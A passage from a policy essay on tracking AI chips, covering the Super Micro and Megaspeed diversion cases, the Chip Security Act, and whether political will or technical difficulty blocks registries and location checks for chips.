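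The chip industry has had scandals but no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave the Chip Security Act new urgency. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers who expected the Megaspeed affair to have the same effect. These cases resemble India's nuclear test, in that sellers found their own products in the wrong hands and the response was stricter export rules. The American government took control of the nuclear industry at home only after the atomic bomb itself. An AI disaster might change opinion as quickly, but a government that waited for one would by then have millions more chips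 to trace.

### How to tell whether politics is the obstacle

Some evidence already suggests that the obstacle is political. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, then imposed its own restrictions on remote access in November 2026. The scandal had changed the situation by then, but nobody had solved a technical problem that stood in the way. Megaspeed is another example. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, yet in November 2026 Bessent was still complaining that the department had been late to restrict exports to it. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

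Technical difficulty better explains the lack of rules on how companies use their chips, because engineers have not yet built a reliable way to prove what a chip has computed. A registry and software location checks don't depend on that technology. If the American government doesn't require either for large domestic clusters, cost and feasibility will not be convincing excuses. Legislators may doubt that American clusters are dangerous, but that is also a political judgement.

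The Chip Security Act offers a fairer test, since Congress appears to want it. If the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026, the 180 days will run out in June 2027. Politics would be the likelier obstacle if the Commerce Department missed that date, accepted companies' own statements as proof of location, or suspended the rules during the next round of trade talks. It would also suggest weak political will if Congress passed the act but left BIS with a dozen officers abroad. If BIS had the money and staff, punished violators and still couldn't find most of the exported chips after two or three years, critics who say chips are too numerous to track would have much stronger evidence.
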